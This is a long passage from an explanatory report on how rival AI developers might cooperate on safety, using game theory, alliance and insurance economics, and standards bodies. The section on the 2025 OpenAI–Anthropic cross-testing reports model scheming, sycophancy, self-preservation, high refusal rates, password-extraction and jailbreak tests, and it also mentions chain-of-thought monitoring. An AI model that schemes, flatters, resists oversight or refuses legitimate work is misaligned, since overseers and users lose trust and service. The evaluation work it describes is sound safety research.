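The weight is a company's patience multiplied by the chance that the game continues. A company that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, and sees an 80% chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, has a weight of 0.72 and should cooperate. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its weight is 0.45 and it should cheat.

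A winner-takes-all race therefore damages cooperation in two ways. A company that expects somebody to win soon has less retaliation to fear, so it gives less weight to future rounds. The prize for cheating also grows, and if it rises from 5 to 9, the weight needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Cooperation can also unravel if everybody knows when the last round will be. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both companies will cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

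Hidden cheating has a similar effect. If a rival needs two years to notice, the cheat collects the payoff of 5 twice before the rival retaliates, and cooperation requires *w*² ≥ ½, or a weight of about 0.71. If it takes five years, the required weight rises to about 0.87. A company that wrongly suspects its rival may also end an agreement that both were keeping.

New entrants have made no promises and have no record to judge. Suppose an entrant's racing lowers what the two careful companies get from 3 to 2. The required weight then rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, although neither company has become less trustworthy. Retaliation is also harder to target when there are several companies. A network that shares warnings can exclude one cheat and carry on, but companies that have agreed to slow down can only punish a cheat by speeding up, which also punishes those that kept their word.

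Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Both companies could also keep cutting corners every year, because neither gains by being careful alone. Trust therefore matters more here than in the single round, where it only made cheating more tempting.

### What rival steel mills told each other

The classic evidence that competitors trade favours comes from the steel industry. For *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at about ten American minimills, relatively small plants that make steel from scrap. At all but one, staff routinely traded production know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another mill, often a person they had met at a conference. Some mills even trained a rival's workers or sent people to help it start up unfamiliar equipment. They did this without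 payment, and no contract required it.

The engineers withheld information that was vital to their own company's position, and had little time for callers who were unlikely to be useful to them later. Most of what they shared was know-how that a competent rival could have worked out eventually, and each piece was worth too little to justify negotiating a licence.

Von Hippel treated this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simple version shows why the knowledge must not be decisive. Two firms each know one useful trick. A trick is worth *v* to any firm that uses it, plus an extra *x* to its owner if the rival doesn't have it.

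| What the firms do | What a firm gets |
|---|---|
| **Both share** | 2*v* |
| **Neither shares** | *v* + *x* |
| **It takes the rival's trick and keeps its own** | 2*v* + *x* |
| **It shares and gets nothing back** | *v* |

Sharing beats secrecy only if *v* is greater than *x*. With these payoffs, the same formula as before gives a required weight on the future of *x*/*v*. If a trick saves any firm 10 (*v*) and keeping it exclusive is worth another 2 (*x*), the firms can trade as long as their weight is at least 0.2. If exclusivity is worth 9, they need at least 0.9. If it is worth 12, they are better off not trading, however patient they are.

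A warning about a jailbreak should have a low *x*, because a developer gains little from being the only one protected, except when the jailbreak embarrasses a rival. A new training method has a high *x*. Some safety research falls between the two. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the company that invents it has a reason to keep it secret.

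The steel evidence is encouraging for sharing information about threats, though it comes from a few firms and relies on what their managers chose to report. It has much less bearing on pacing, because the mills helped each other make steel more efficiently but none agreed to make less of it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results on the same day. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI laboratories. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

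In one of OpenAI's tests, a model received a secret password and then messages designed to trick it into revealing the password. Both Claude models got perfect scores, as did OpenAI's o3. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although in one scenario the difference from o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On questions meant to catch models inventing facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more. In tests for scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of its own ends, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

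Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, sabotage and self-preservation, among other things. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

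These results don't provide a ranking of the models. OpenAI warned that each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people attacking particular OpenAI models, so replaying them against Claude could miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The exchange was more useful for showing each company tests it hadn't thought of. Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", for example, went beyond what OpenAI normally checked. OpenAI also concluded that common testing software would make the next round easier.

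The exercise fits von Hippel's condition well. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI ran its tests through a public interface, so neither company had to reveal much that a paying customer couldn't find out. Publication also gave both companies a reason to fix the problems the other had found. But the results came too late to delay the release of any model they covered, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. The published findings included no pass mark, each company decided what to do about its own failures, and a developer with something to hide could have declined to take part.

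Rivals can work together more easily on research papers. Anthropic describes one in which participants in its fellows programme led a team that included researchers at Thinking Machines. The team generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The scenarios also exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the written rules developers give their models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers can help catch misbehaviour. They urged developers to consider whether their training choices might make that reasoning less informative.

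Papers like these give researchers at different companies a common vocabulary and practice at working together, which is how a professional clan might form. They also benefit even companies that contributed nothing, so nobody can use access to them as a reward for good behaviour. Employers generally choose what to publish, and commercially important findings are the least likely to appear.

### More than a thousand signatures

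On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. Axios called the problem they described a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

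A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list had reached 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

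*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by that evening. He also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. A network of this kind covers people who already know and trust each other, and it may leave out the company whose restraint matters most.

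Staff at rival companies had already joined forces in February 2026, when more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The July statement attracted far more people, but Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore better evidence that the companies wanted someone to make a slowdown possible than that staff can push companies where they don't want to go.

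The wording was vague enough for people with very different views to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the wording suggested, but thought a blunter text would have lost signatures, including some important ones. Both are probably right. Over a thousand people agreed that the world needs a way to slow or stop AI development, without settling when it should be used.

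The statement made it easier for executives and politicians to discuss a slowdown openly, and it showed every signatory how many people at rival companies shared their worry. In the repeated game, knowing this can help companies move from mutual corner-cutting to mutual care. But the statement changed none of the payoffs. No signatory promised to do anything, and most had no authority to commit their employer. They asked a government to do what their network couldn't, so they had no obvious next step when President Trump refused in September to slow AI development. That same month, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws were still calling on developers, in a letter, to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

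### Why growing networks need an administrator

Two companies can organise an exchange of tests with a few phone calls. Six companies have 15 pairs of partners who need to get along, and twelve companies have 66. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis asked how a network should run itself as it grows, and described three ways:

- The members can run it together, with no separate staff. This works best when there are few of them, most trust each other and they largely agree on what they want.
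- One member can take the lead and coordinate the rest. This can work when the members don't trust each other much, as long as they trust the leader.
- The members can set up a separate organisation to run the network. This suits a larger group, especially one that needs skills its members lack or that has to deal with outsiders such as governments.

Growth pushes a network away from the first arrangement because meetings multiply and members start leaving the work to each other. Distrust does too, because members want somebody else to handle sensitive information and chase up missing contributions. Provan and Kenis offer these as propositions for others to test.

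A lead company would be a poor choice to run a network of AI developers, because it would see its rivals' weaknesses first and could choose tests that suited its own models. This leaves a separate administrator, which is roughly the role of the Frontier Model Forum. An administrator could remove a company's name from an incident report before passing it on. It could also make hidden cheating easier to catch by recording which companies share information and which only receive it.

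But Provan and Kenis expected an administrator to need fairly strong agreement among members about their goals. Developers all want to prevent jailbreaks, but they are far from agreeing on pacing. They haven't agreed what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last.

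## How far can contracts between companies go?

The parties to a contract have to write down what each company will do, how the others will know it has done it, and what happens if it hasn't, whereas members of an informal network can leave these details open.

A developer can sign safety contracts with rivals, outside evaluators and auditors, insurers, and customers. The table gives typical terms.

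| Contract with | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A rival developer** | To share warnings, swap tests or hold back | The rivals themselves, or someone they appoint | Damages if a court can establish the breach, otherwise lost cooperation | Harm to the public, and developers that didn't sign |
| **An evaluator or auditor** | Access to a model in return for tests and confidentiality | The evaluator, as far as its access goes | Damages for leaking secrets, but often only bad publicity for hiding a problem | What the developer must do if its model fails |
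| **An insurer** | To pay for listed losses in return for a premium | The insurer, before selling the policy and after a claim | A refused claim, a higher premium or no cover | Losses above the policy limit |
| **A customer** | A service, with limits on how the customer may use it | Both sides | Lost business or damages | People affected by the service who never signed |

### Suing a rival for cutting corners

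In the payoff table from the first section, a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 5 and the rival gets 0. Suppose the two sign a contract under which a company that cuts corners while the other is careful must pay the other damages of *d*. The first company now gets 5 − *d* and the careful one gets *d*. If *d* is more than 2, each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If its rival is careful, it gets 3 by being careful too, which is more than 5 − *d*. If its rival cuts corners, it gets *d* by being careful, which is more than the 1 it would get by cutting corners too. In theory, a contract can therefore solve the prisoner's dilemma without trust or repeated dealing.

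A breach can be hard to prove. If a court finds against a cheat only one time in four, the damages have to be more than 8 to deter cheating. The cheat made only 5, so it may not be able to pay that much. A court may also refuse to award it, because the careful company lost only 3 and American courts generally don't enforce a damages clause that looks like a punishment.

Real agreements between AI developers are much more modest. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which were already on sale. OpenAI once made a promise that went much further and resembles an early draft of a contract.

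In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

This was a pledge in OpenAI's charter, and no other company could have sued over it. The charter didn't appoint anyone to decide whether a rival was value-aligned or had reached even odds of success, so OpenAI would have had to judge both for itself, just when it had the most to lose by stepping aside. The charter set no penalty for continuing to compete. "Assisting" could have meant anything from handing over chips and researchers to giving advice.

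OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still treated the clause as important, mentioning it alongside a cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the company's new principles of April 2026 leave it out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) also noticed the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The old charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it isn't clear whether the promise stands.

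A company can rewrite its own pledges whenever it likes, but it needs the other side's consent to change a contract. OpenAI, for example, changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

Developers might be able to turn the charter's idea into a real contract if the company that stood aside got something in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100, and that the leader has a 60% chance of winning and its pursuer 40%. If both race to the end, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing, so the leader can expect 48 and the pursuer 32. If the pursuer stands aside, the chance of disaster falls to 5% and the leader is otherwise certain to win, so it can expect 95. If the leader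 promised the pursuer 40% of its winnings, the pursuer could expect 38 and the leader 57, so both would be better off than if they had raced.

The pursuer would need to believe that a court could collect the money from a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world. Competition authorities would also scrutinize one company paying another to leave the race. And the two companies would have to agree on their odds of winning, when each probably thinks it is about to win.

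### Letting evaluators in

According to transaction cost theory, outside auditing should involve a contract and an independent third party. Evaluators have often had to deal directly with the developer instead, and the terms of access largely determine what they can find out. Those terms cover which version of the model evaluators may test, for how long, whether its safeguards are switched off, what they may ask the staff and what they may publish.

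METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, disclosed some of the terms under which it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model and its training, and METR's conclusions relied partly on those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before it came out.

A developer has good reasons to want the right to remove trade secrets from an evaluator's report, because an evaluator with deep access will see things that competitors would want to know. But the developer can also use that right to delay or soften a bad result, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. METR could at least tell its readers about the condition. A contract could do better by letting a neutral person decide which passages are really secret.

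The penalties are also unequal. An evaluator that leaks a secret may face a lawsuit, while a developer that supplies a weaker version of its model, or fails to mention a worrying internal test, may face no penalty unless someone finds out. The evaluator probably also wants to be invited back, and there are only a few frontier developers. If its income comes equally from three of them, offending one puts a third of it at risk. Refusing payment from developers removes that pressure, but the evaluator still needs access to their models.

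Under a testing contract, the evaluator's job also normally ends with a report. Unless the contract gives the evaluator some say over the release, the developer decides what to do about a bad result. A developer could promise not to release a model until the evaluator was satisfied, but that would make the evaluator much more powerful and disputes over who chooses it much more intense.

### What insurers and customers can demand

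Insurers have a reason to care about safety because they pay for accidents. Suppose a safeguard would cut a developer's yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 4% to 2%. The expected claim falls from $2 million to $1 million, so the insurer can take up to $1 million off the premium. If the safeguard costs less than that, the developer should install it even without a regulator's involvement.

Insurance discounts reward safeguards only up to the policy limit. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. It prevents $200 million of expected harm a year, but an insurer that covers only the first $50 million has no reason to offer a discount of more than $1 million. If the safeguard costs $5 million, society would gain far more than that from it, but the insurance contract gives nobody enough reason to buy it. The gap between the harm prevented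 and the discount is widest for catastrophes. Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

The insurance market for AI was still developing in 2026. In September, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, as part of a rollout it had announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Insurers call this cover "affirmative" because the policy names the AI risk, so the parties don't have to argue after a loss about whether it is covered. But intellectual property disputes are very different from the accidents that worry safety researchers most.

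Most insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in Recamara's *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (2026). An insurer that takes on a risk by accident hasn't charged for it. The customer then pays the same premium whether or not its agents are well controlled, so the policy gives it no incentive to improve safety.

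Certificates could help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines certification with insurance. It wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, auditors check companies against it, and the results inform the companies' insurance. Companies can also get certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

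Customers can put safety terms in their contracts and go elsewhere if a developer won't accept them. A bank that uses AI agents might require the developer to report any serious incident within a day. But a big customer can use its buying power against safety limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. Desmarais reports that the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude.

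Anthropic's limits therefore hurt it with some customers and helped it with others. This is a weakness of relying on the freedom to deal elsewhere, because developers' incentives then depend on what their customers want, and the people most at risk may not be customers.

### Choosing your own regulator

Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers who applied the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies in 2019, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed using contracts to do a regulator's job. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes how it would work:

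- A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an accident rate below some limit, and licenses several private regulators to pursue them.
- The private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits, develop their own methods. These might include risk assessment tools, special hardware or procedures for handling complaints.
- Developers buy regulation from whichever licensed regulator they prefer, and that regulator then supervises them directly.
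- The government supervises the private regulators and checks that they are achieving the outcomes it set.

Competition should make regulation cheaper and quicker to adapt. A private regulator that finds a better way to test agents could adopt it without waiting for a new law, and win customers because its tests take a week instead of a month. The regulators aren't supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public goals, since the government sets the same goals for all of them.

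The obvious danger is that developers will shop for a lenient regulator. Whether a private regulator relaxes its standards to attract them depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose leniency would bring it an extra profit of 10 and its licence is worth 100. It should stay strict if it sees more than a 10% chance that it will lose its licence for being lenient. But frontier AI has few developers, so each is a very valuable customer. If keeping one big developer happy is worth 40, that chance has to be more than 40% for the regulator to stay strict.

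A government would struggle to make that threat believable for rare disasters. Suppose a developer under strict regulation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one under lenient regulation has a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has an 82% chance. A government that looked only at outcomes would learn very little in a decade, and most of that would come from a catastrophe. It would also have to examine the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

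In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later and fuller version of their proposal, Hadfield and Clark write that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, but that governments should quickly add them to their options. They also point out that private regulators needn't coordinate their work globally. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, argued for a market in AI testing companies.

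The proposal seems most promising for frequent harms, such as successful jailbreaks or leaks of customer data, because a government could count them and compare regulators within months. It also depends on the state, because developers would probably not pay for supervision unless the law made them, and only a government can take a licence away.

### How companies guard secrets from their partners

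There is little evidence yet on safety contracts in AI, but companies have long experience working with partners they can't fully trust. In a research and development (R&D) alliance, two or more companies develop technology together, and each risks teaching its partner something the partner will later use against it. Economists call this an appropriability hazard.

The alliance can be a contract or a joint venture. *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) gives examples of both. Ramtron and Fujitsu developed ferroelectric technology together under a contract, and each managed the work at its own site. Flex Products and SICPA Industries set up a joint venture, a new company they owned together. It could take on a task only by a unanimous vote of a committee on which the two companies had equal numbers. Partners in a joint venture can watch each other more closely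 and have less to gain by cheating, because each owns part of the result, but they take longer to make decisions.

In 1997 Joanne Oxley found that companies chose joint ventures more often when contracts protected their knowledge poorly. Sampson reports that they did so when an alliance covered a wider range of technology or more than one kind of activity, since both make it harder to say in advance who owes what. Having more partners seemed to have the same effect. Williamson expected companies to move from market towards hierarchy under these conditions.

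Sampson studied 464 R&D alliances that telecoms equipment companies began between 1991 and 1993. Only 14% were joint ventures. Companies were more likely to choose one when there were more than two partners, and less likely when the partners came from countries where the law was dependable. They were also more likely to choose joint ventures for very ambitious projects, as the theory predicts, and, oddly, for narrow ones, which should have been easy to handle by contract. Sampson suggests that the narrow projects may have been complicated in other ways, because more of them crossed borders.

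Companies can also protect themselves by limiting what they do together. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) examined 208 alliances from 1996 in electronics and telecoms equipment. In 63% of them, the partners did only research and development together. The rest also made or sold products together, which speeds up development but exposes far more of how each company works.

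Rivals were more cautious about cooperating beyond research. Fifteen per cent of the research-only alliances brought together companies from the same narrowly defined industry, compared with none of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing but not manufacturing. Partners from the same country, who are more likely to compete for the same customers, also tended to stick to research. Companies that weren't among the industry's leaders were more willing to combine research, manufacturing and marketing, perhaps because they had less to lose and wanted to catch up.

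Oxley and Sampson considered whether companies were just avoiding trouble with competition authorities. They thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, because American law had been fairly friendly to joint research since 1984. Companies worried about the authorities should also have been most cautious about joint ventures, which attract closer scrutiny, but the data generally didn't show that pattern.

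This fits the test swap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which left out unreleased models and training methods. If AI developers behave like electronics companies, the leaders will be the least willing to go beyond that. But some leaks are hard to prevent in any joint research. Oxley and Sampson list hints about a partner's strategy, data for comparing its performance with one's own, and the names of good people to hire away. A developer that sends its best safety researchers to a joint project therefore risks losing them to its partner.

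### When too much structure costs more than too little

Most studies of alliances examine which form companies chose, but Sampson also examined what happened to those that chose badly. Sampson first used features of each alliance, such as the number of partners and the quality of the courts, to estimate how likely it was to be a joint venture. A high likelihood meant that the alliance was hazardous and should have been a joint venture. Sampson then counted the patents each company applied for in the next four years, weighting each by how often later patents cited it, and corrected for companies not having chosen their form at random.

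Companies that had chosen the wrong form had a typical weighted count of 135. Sampson estimated that the right form would have raised it to 220, an improvement of 62%. Nearly all of that improvement would have come from avoiding one kind of mistake, as the estimates below show.

| Weighted patents over four years | Under a contract | In a joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-hazard alliance** | 107 | 26 |
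| **High-hazard alliance** | 109 | 113 |

Companies lost three-quarters of their innovation when they set up a joint venture where a contract would have been enough, but almost none when they used a contract where they needed a joint venture. Sampson suggests that bureaucracy may be especially bad for new ideas, or that partners with a weak contract protect themselves in other ways, such as by giving each company a separate stage of the work.

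Joint ventures did even worse when they had more than two partners. The estimates imply that companies in these ventures produced only about a fifth as many weighted patents as similar companies in two-partner ventures. The number of partners made no clear difference under contracts. Yet companies were more likely to choose a joint venture when there were several partners.

The patent counts cover everything a company patented, because Sampson had no reliable way to link patents to a particular alliance. Joint ventures may also have taken on longer projects that produced patents only after the four years were up. Still, the difference between 107 and 26 is large enough to worry anyone who wants six AI developers to run a joint research body by unanimous vote. For sharing warnings or developing a new test, a light contract may work better.

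Slowness matters less for decisions about releasing dangerous models. A committee that takes three months to approve anything is badly suited to inventing things, but it may be tolerable as a check on releases.

### Do contracts drive out trust?

Many companies ally with the same partner several times. In 1995 Ranjay Gulati criticized studies of alliances for ignoring this history, and found that companies that had allied before used joint ventures less often. The natural explanation is that they had come to trust each other, so a contract was enough. If so, small agreements between AI developers now could make bigger ones easier later.

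Later evidence is mixed. Earlier alliances between the same partners made no difference to the choice of form in the 464 alliances that Sampson studied, or in the 208 that Oxley and Sampson examined. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, Gulati and Sytch (2008) used data on the suppliers of two big American carmakers and found that trust didn't grow steadily with experience, and that relationships went through a period of ambivalence early on. Frontier developers have been testing each other's models only since 2025, so they may still be in that period.

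Powell's account of networks and Ghoshal and Moran's criticism of Williamson both raised the worry that formal safeguards could spoil the goodwill between partners. Poppo and Zenger tested this in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), using survey data on companies that bought information services. Managers who wrote more detailed, customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and the combination was linked to better results. This is probably because a contract makes expectations clear and trust helps partners handle whatever it leaves out.

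Other researchers have found that trust replaces some contract terms, or that the two are unrelated, so this isn't settled. A survey also can't easily establish whether contracts build trust or whether people who trust each other find it easier to write good contracts. But this evidence gives AI developers no strong reason to avoid written agreements for fear of offending each other. They exchanged tests on friendly terms in 2025, and could probably put the date of the next exchange and the models it will cover in writing without harming that relationship.

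Disputes between companies may harm their relationship more than formal contracts do. *Working Together and Working It Out* examines 102 contract disputes from the files of one European law firm between 1991 and 2005, and raises the possibility that past conflicts weaken the trust companies need to settle later ones privately. Developers that expect to disagree, for example about whether a test result counts as a fail, would be wise to choose an arbitrator before their first dispute.

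### What research consortia did for their members

In 1987 fourteen leading American chip companies, worried about their shrinking market share, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The government gave it $100 million a year. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) used data on all US semiconductor firms to find out what SEMATECH had done for its members.

One hypothesis was that SEMATECH committed its members to spend more on research that also benefits other companies. Each company spends too little on such research on its own, because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. The other hypothesis was that SEMATECH let members spend less by sharing research they would otherwise have duplicated. *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the working-paper version, explains that the first would justify a subsidy. The second is a weaker argument for a subsidy, since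 companies that save money by sharing research have enough reason to pay for it themselves.

Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH membership slightly reduced a company's R&D spending relative to its sales. The effect was only marginally significant, but according to *SEMATECH Revisited* they took it to mean that the consortium mainly cut duplicated work. On that reading, fourteen rivals with a large government subsidy did together, for less money, what they would otherwise have done separately.

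AI developers could save money in the same way by sharing safety tests. If six of them would each spend $10 million on a test for biological weapons knowledge, and one shared test costs $15 million, together they save $45 million. But safety research that mainly protects the public, or that helps rivals as much as the company paying for it, is more like the research that SEMATECH's members might have committed to but apparently didn't.

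In 2002, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied many of Japan's government-sponsored research consortia by comparing members' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after they took part. The consortia did best when members had a lot to learn from each other and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, although that link was weak. For AI safety, this favours joint work on basic questions, such as how to read a model's reasoning, over work close to the products developers sell.

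### Who gets the benefit

The alliance studies apply only partly to AI safety. The companies in them chose their partners, mostly picked only one, and usually avoided direct rivals. Just 13% of the 1996 alliances included two companies from the same narrow industry. An agreement on pacing needs nearly all of the rivals closest to the frontier. The studies also leave out alliances that companies considered and rejected, and the hardest cases may be among those.

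A deeper difference is that an alliance makes something its members can divide, such as patents, products or savings, so a partner that contributes more can ask for a bigger share. Much of the benefit of safety can't be divided this way because it goes to people outside the companies.

Suppose two developers could build a safeguard together for 10. It would be worth 4 to each of them, through fewer accidents and happier customers, and 30 to everyone else. The total benefit is 38, so the safeguard is worth building. But the developers get only 8 of that, so no contract between them can cover the cost, however well they draft it or however much they trust each other. The public would pay the missing 2 if bargaining were free.

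Some safety work doesn't have this problem. Fixing a jailbreak that embarrasses both companies may be worth more to them than it costs, and so may building a shared test that each would otherwise have to build alone. Contracts should work reasonably well for such work, and it would be a mistake to wait for a government to act. But the private benefits of safety work are likely to be smallest, compared with the public ones, for the worst dangers, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, however many people it harms.

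The law can change how much of the benefit the developers receive. If each developer had to pay compensation for accidents, and the safeguard saved each of them another 2 in expected claims, the safeguard would be worth 12 to the pair. A contract to split the cost of 10 would then be easy to write.

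## What does the record of standards bodies show?

Two developers can share the cost of a safeguard more easily if they already agree on how to tell whether it works. Standards bodies write common rules for judging this, usually by consensus of their members. Yates and Murphy trace this consensus method to engineering societies in the late nineteenth century. It later became the basis for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its national members.

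Most of the evidence concerns compatibility standards, which let one company's products work with another's. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites a count of 250 such standards in a typical laptop. Consortia wrote 44% of them, formally accredited bodies 36% and individual companies 20%.

### From proposal to publication

At ISO, a member proposes a standard and the relevant committee votes on whether to take it on. A working group of experts writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and national standards bodies then vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

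The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the rules that computers follow to exchange data, decides by consensus rather than by ballot. Anyone can send a draft to one of its working groups, which debates it by email and at three meetings a year. When the chair thinks the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning support from well over 51% of active participants, the draft goes to a steering group, which asks the whole IETF for comments and publishes the draft if it sees no problem.

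Neither organisation can force anyone to use its standards, but customers can. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Walmart helped settle a standard for radio tags by committing to one specification, and how US government policy encourages agencies to use consensus standards. Liability can have a similar effect, because a company sued after an accident may cite a standard it followed as evidence of reasonable care. The European Union goes further with "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under EU law, a product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

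### Committees agree more often, markets sooner

Companies can also settle on a standard without a committee, if one of them launches a product and the others copy it. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared the two methods for companies that all want a common standard but each prefer their own, like the friends choosing between Bach and Stravinsky.

In a committee, each company insists on its own design until one gives in. In the market, a company wins if it commits to its design first and the other follows, but if both commit at once, they are stuck with incompatible products.

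In a simplified version with invented numbers, a company gets 4 if its own design becomes the standard, 2 if its rival's does and 0 if the designs stay incompatible. Each round of delay reduces the value of any later agreement by 10%. If both companies give in during the same round, they toss a coin to choose the standard. Neither knows what the other will do next, so each gives in with some probability, which settles where giving in and waiting are worth the same.

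| | Committee | Market race |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a company gives in (committee) or commits (market) each round** | 10% | 54% |
| **Average number of rounds** | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| **Chance of ending up incompatible** | 0% | 37% |
| **Expected payoff for each company** | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The committee takes four times as long but always ends in agreement, which is worth the wait in this case. It takes much longer when the gap between what the winner and the loser get is larger. If the winner gets 5 and the loser 1, the total is still 6, but the committee needs about 20 rounds.

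Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture, in which companies negotiate but any of them can launch without waiting for agreement. As Farrell and Simcoe explain, this combines the strengths of both methods. Talking makes the companies less likely to split, and the possibility of a launch keeps the talks from dragging on. The IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", follows the same logic.

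Another way to end a deadlock is to let a neutral outsider impose a standard. Farrell and Simcoe found in a model that this often works better than letting the committee carry on, even if the outsider knows little about the technology. Waiting is sometimes better, because companies with better designs tend to hold out longer, so an early decision may pick a worse design.

### What commercial stakes did to the IETF

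The IETF's early members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the private-sector share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001, and standards took longer to agree. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) investigated whether the growth in private-sector participation had caused the slowdown.

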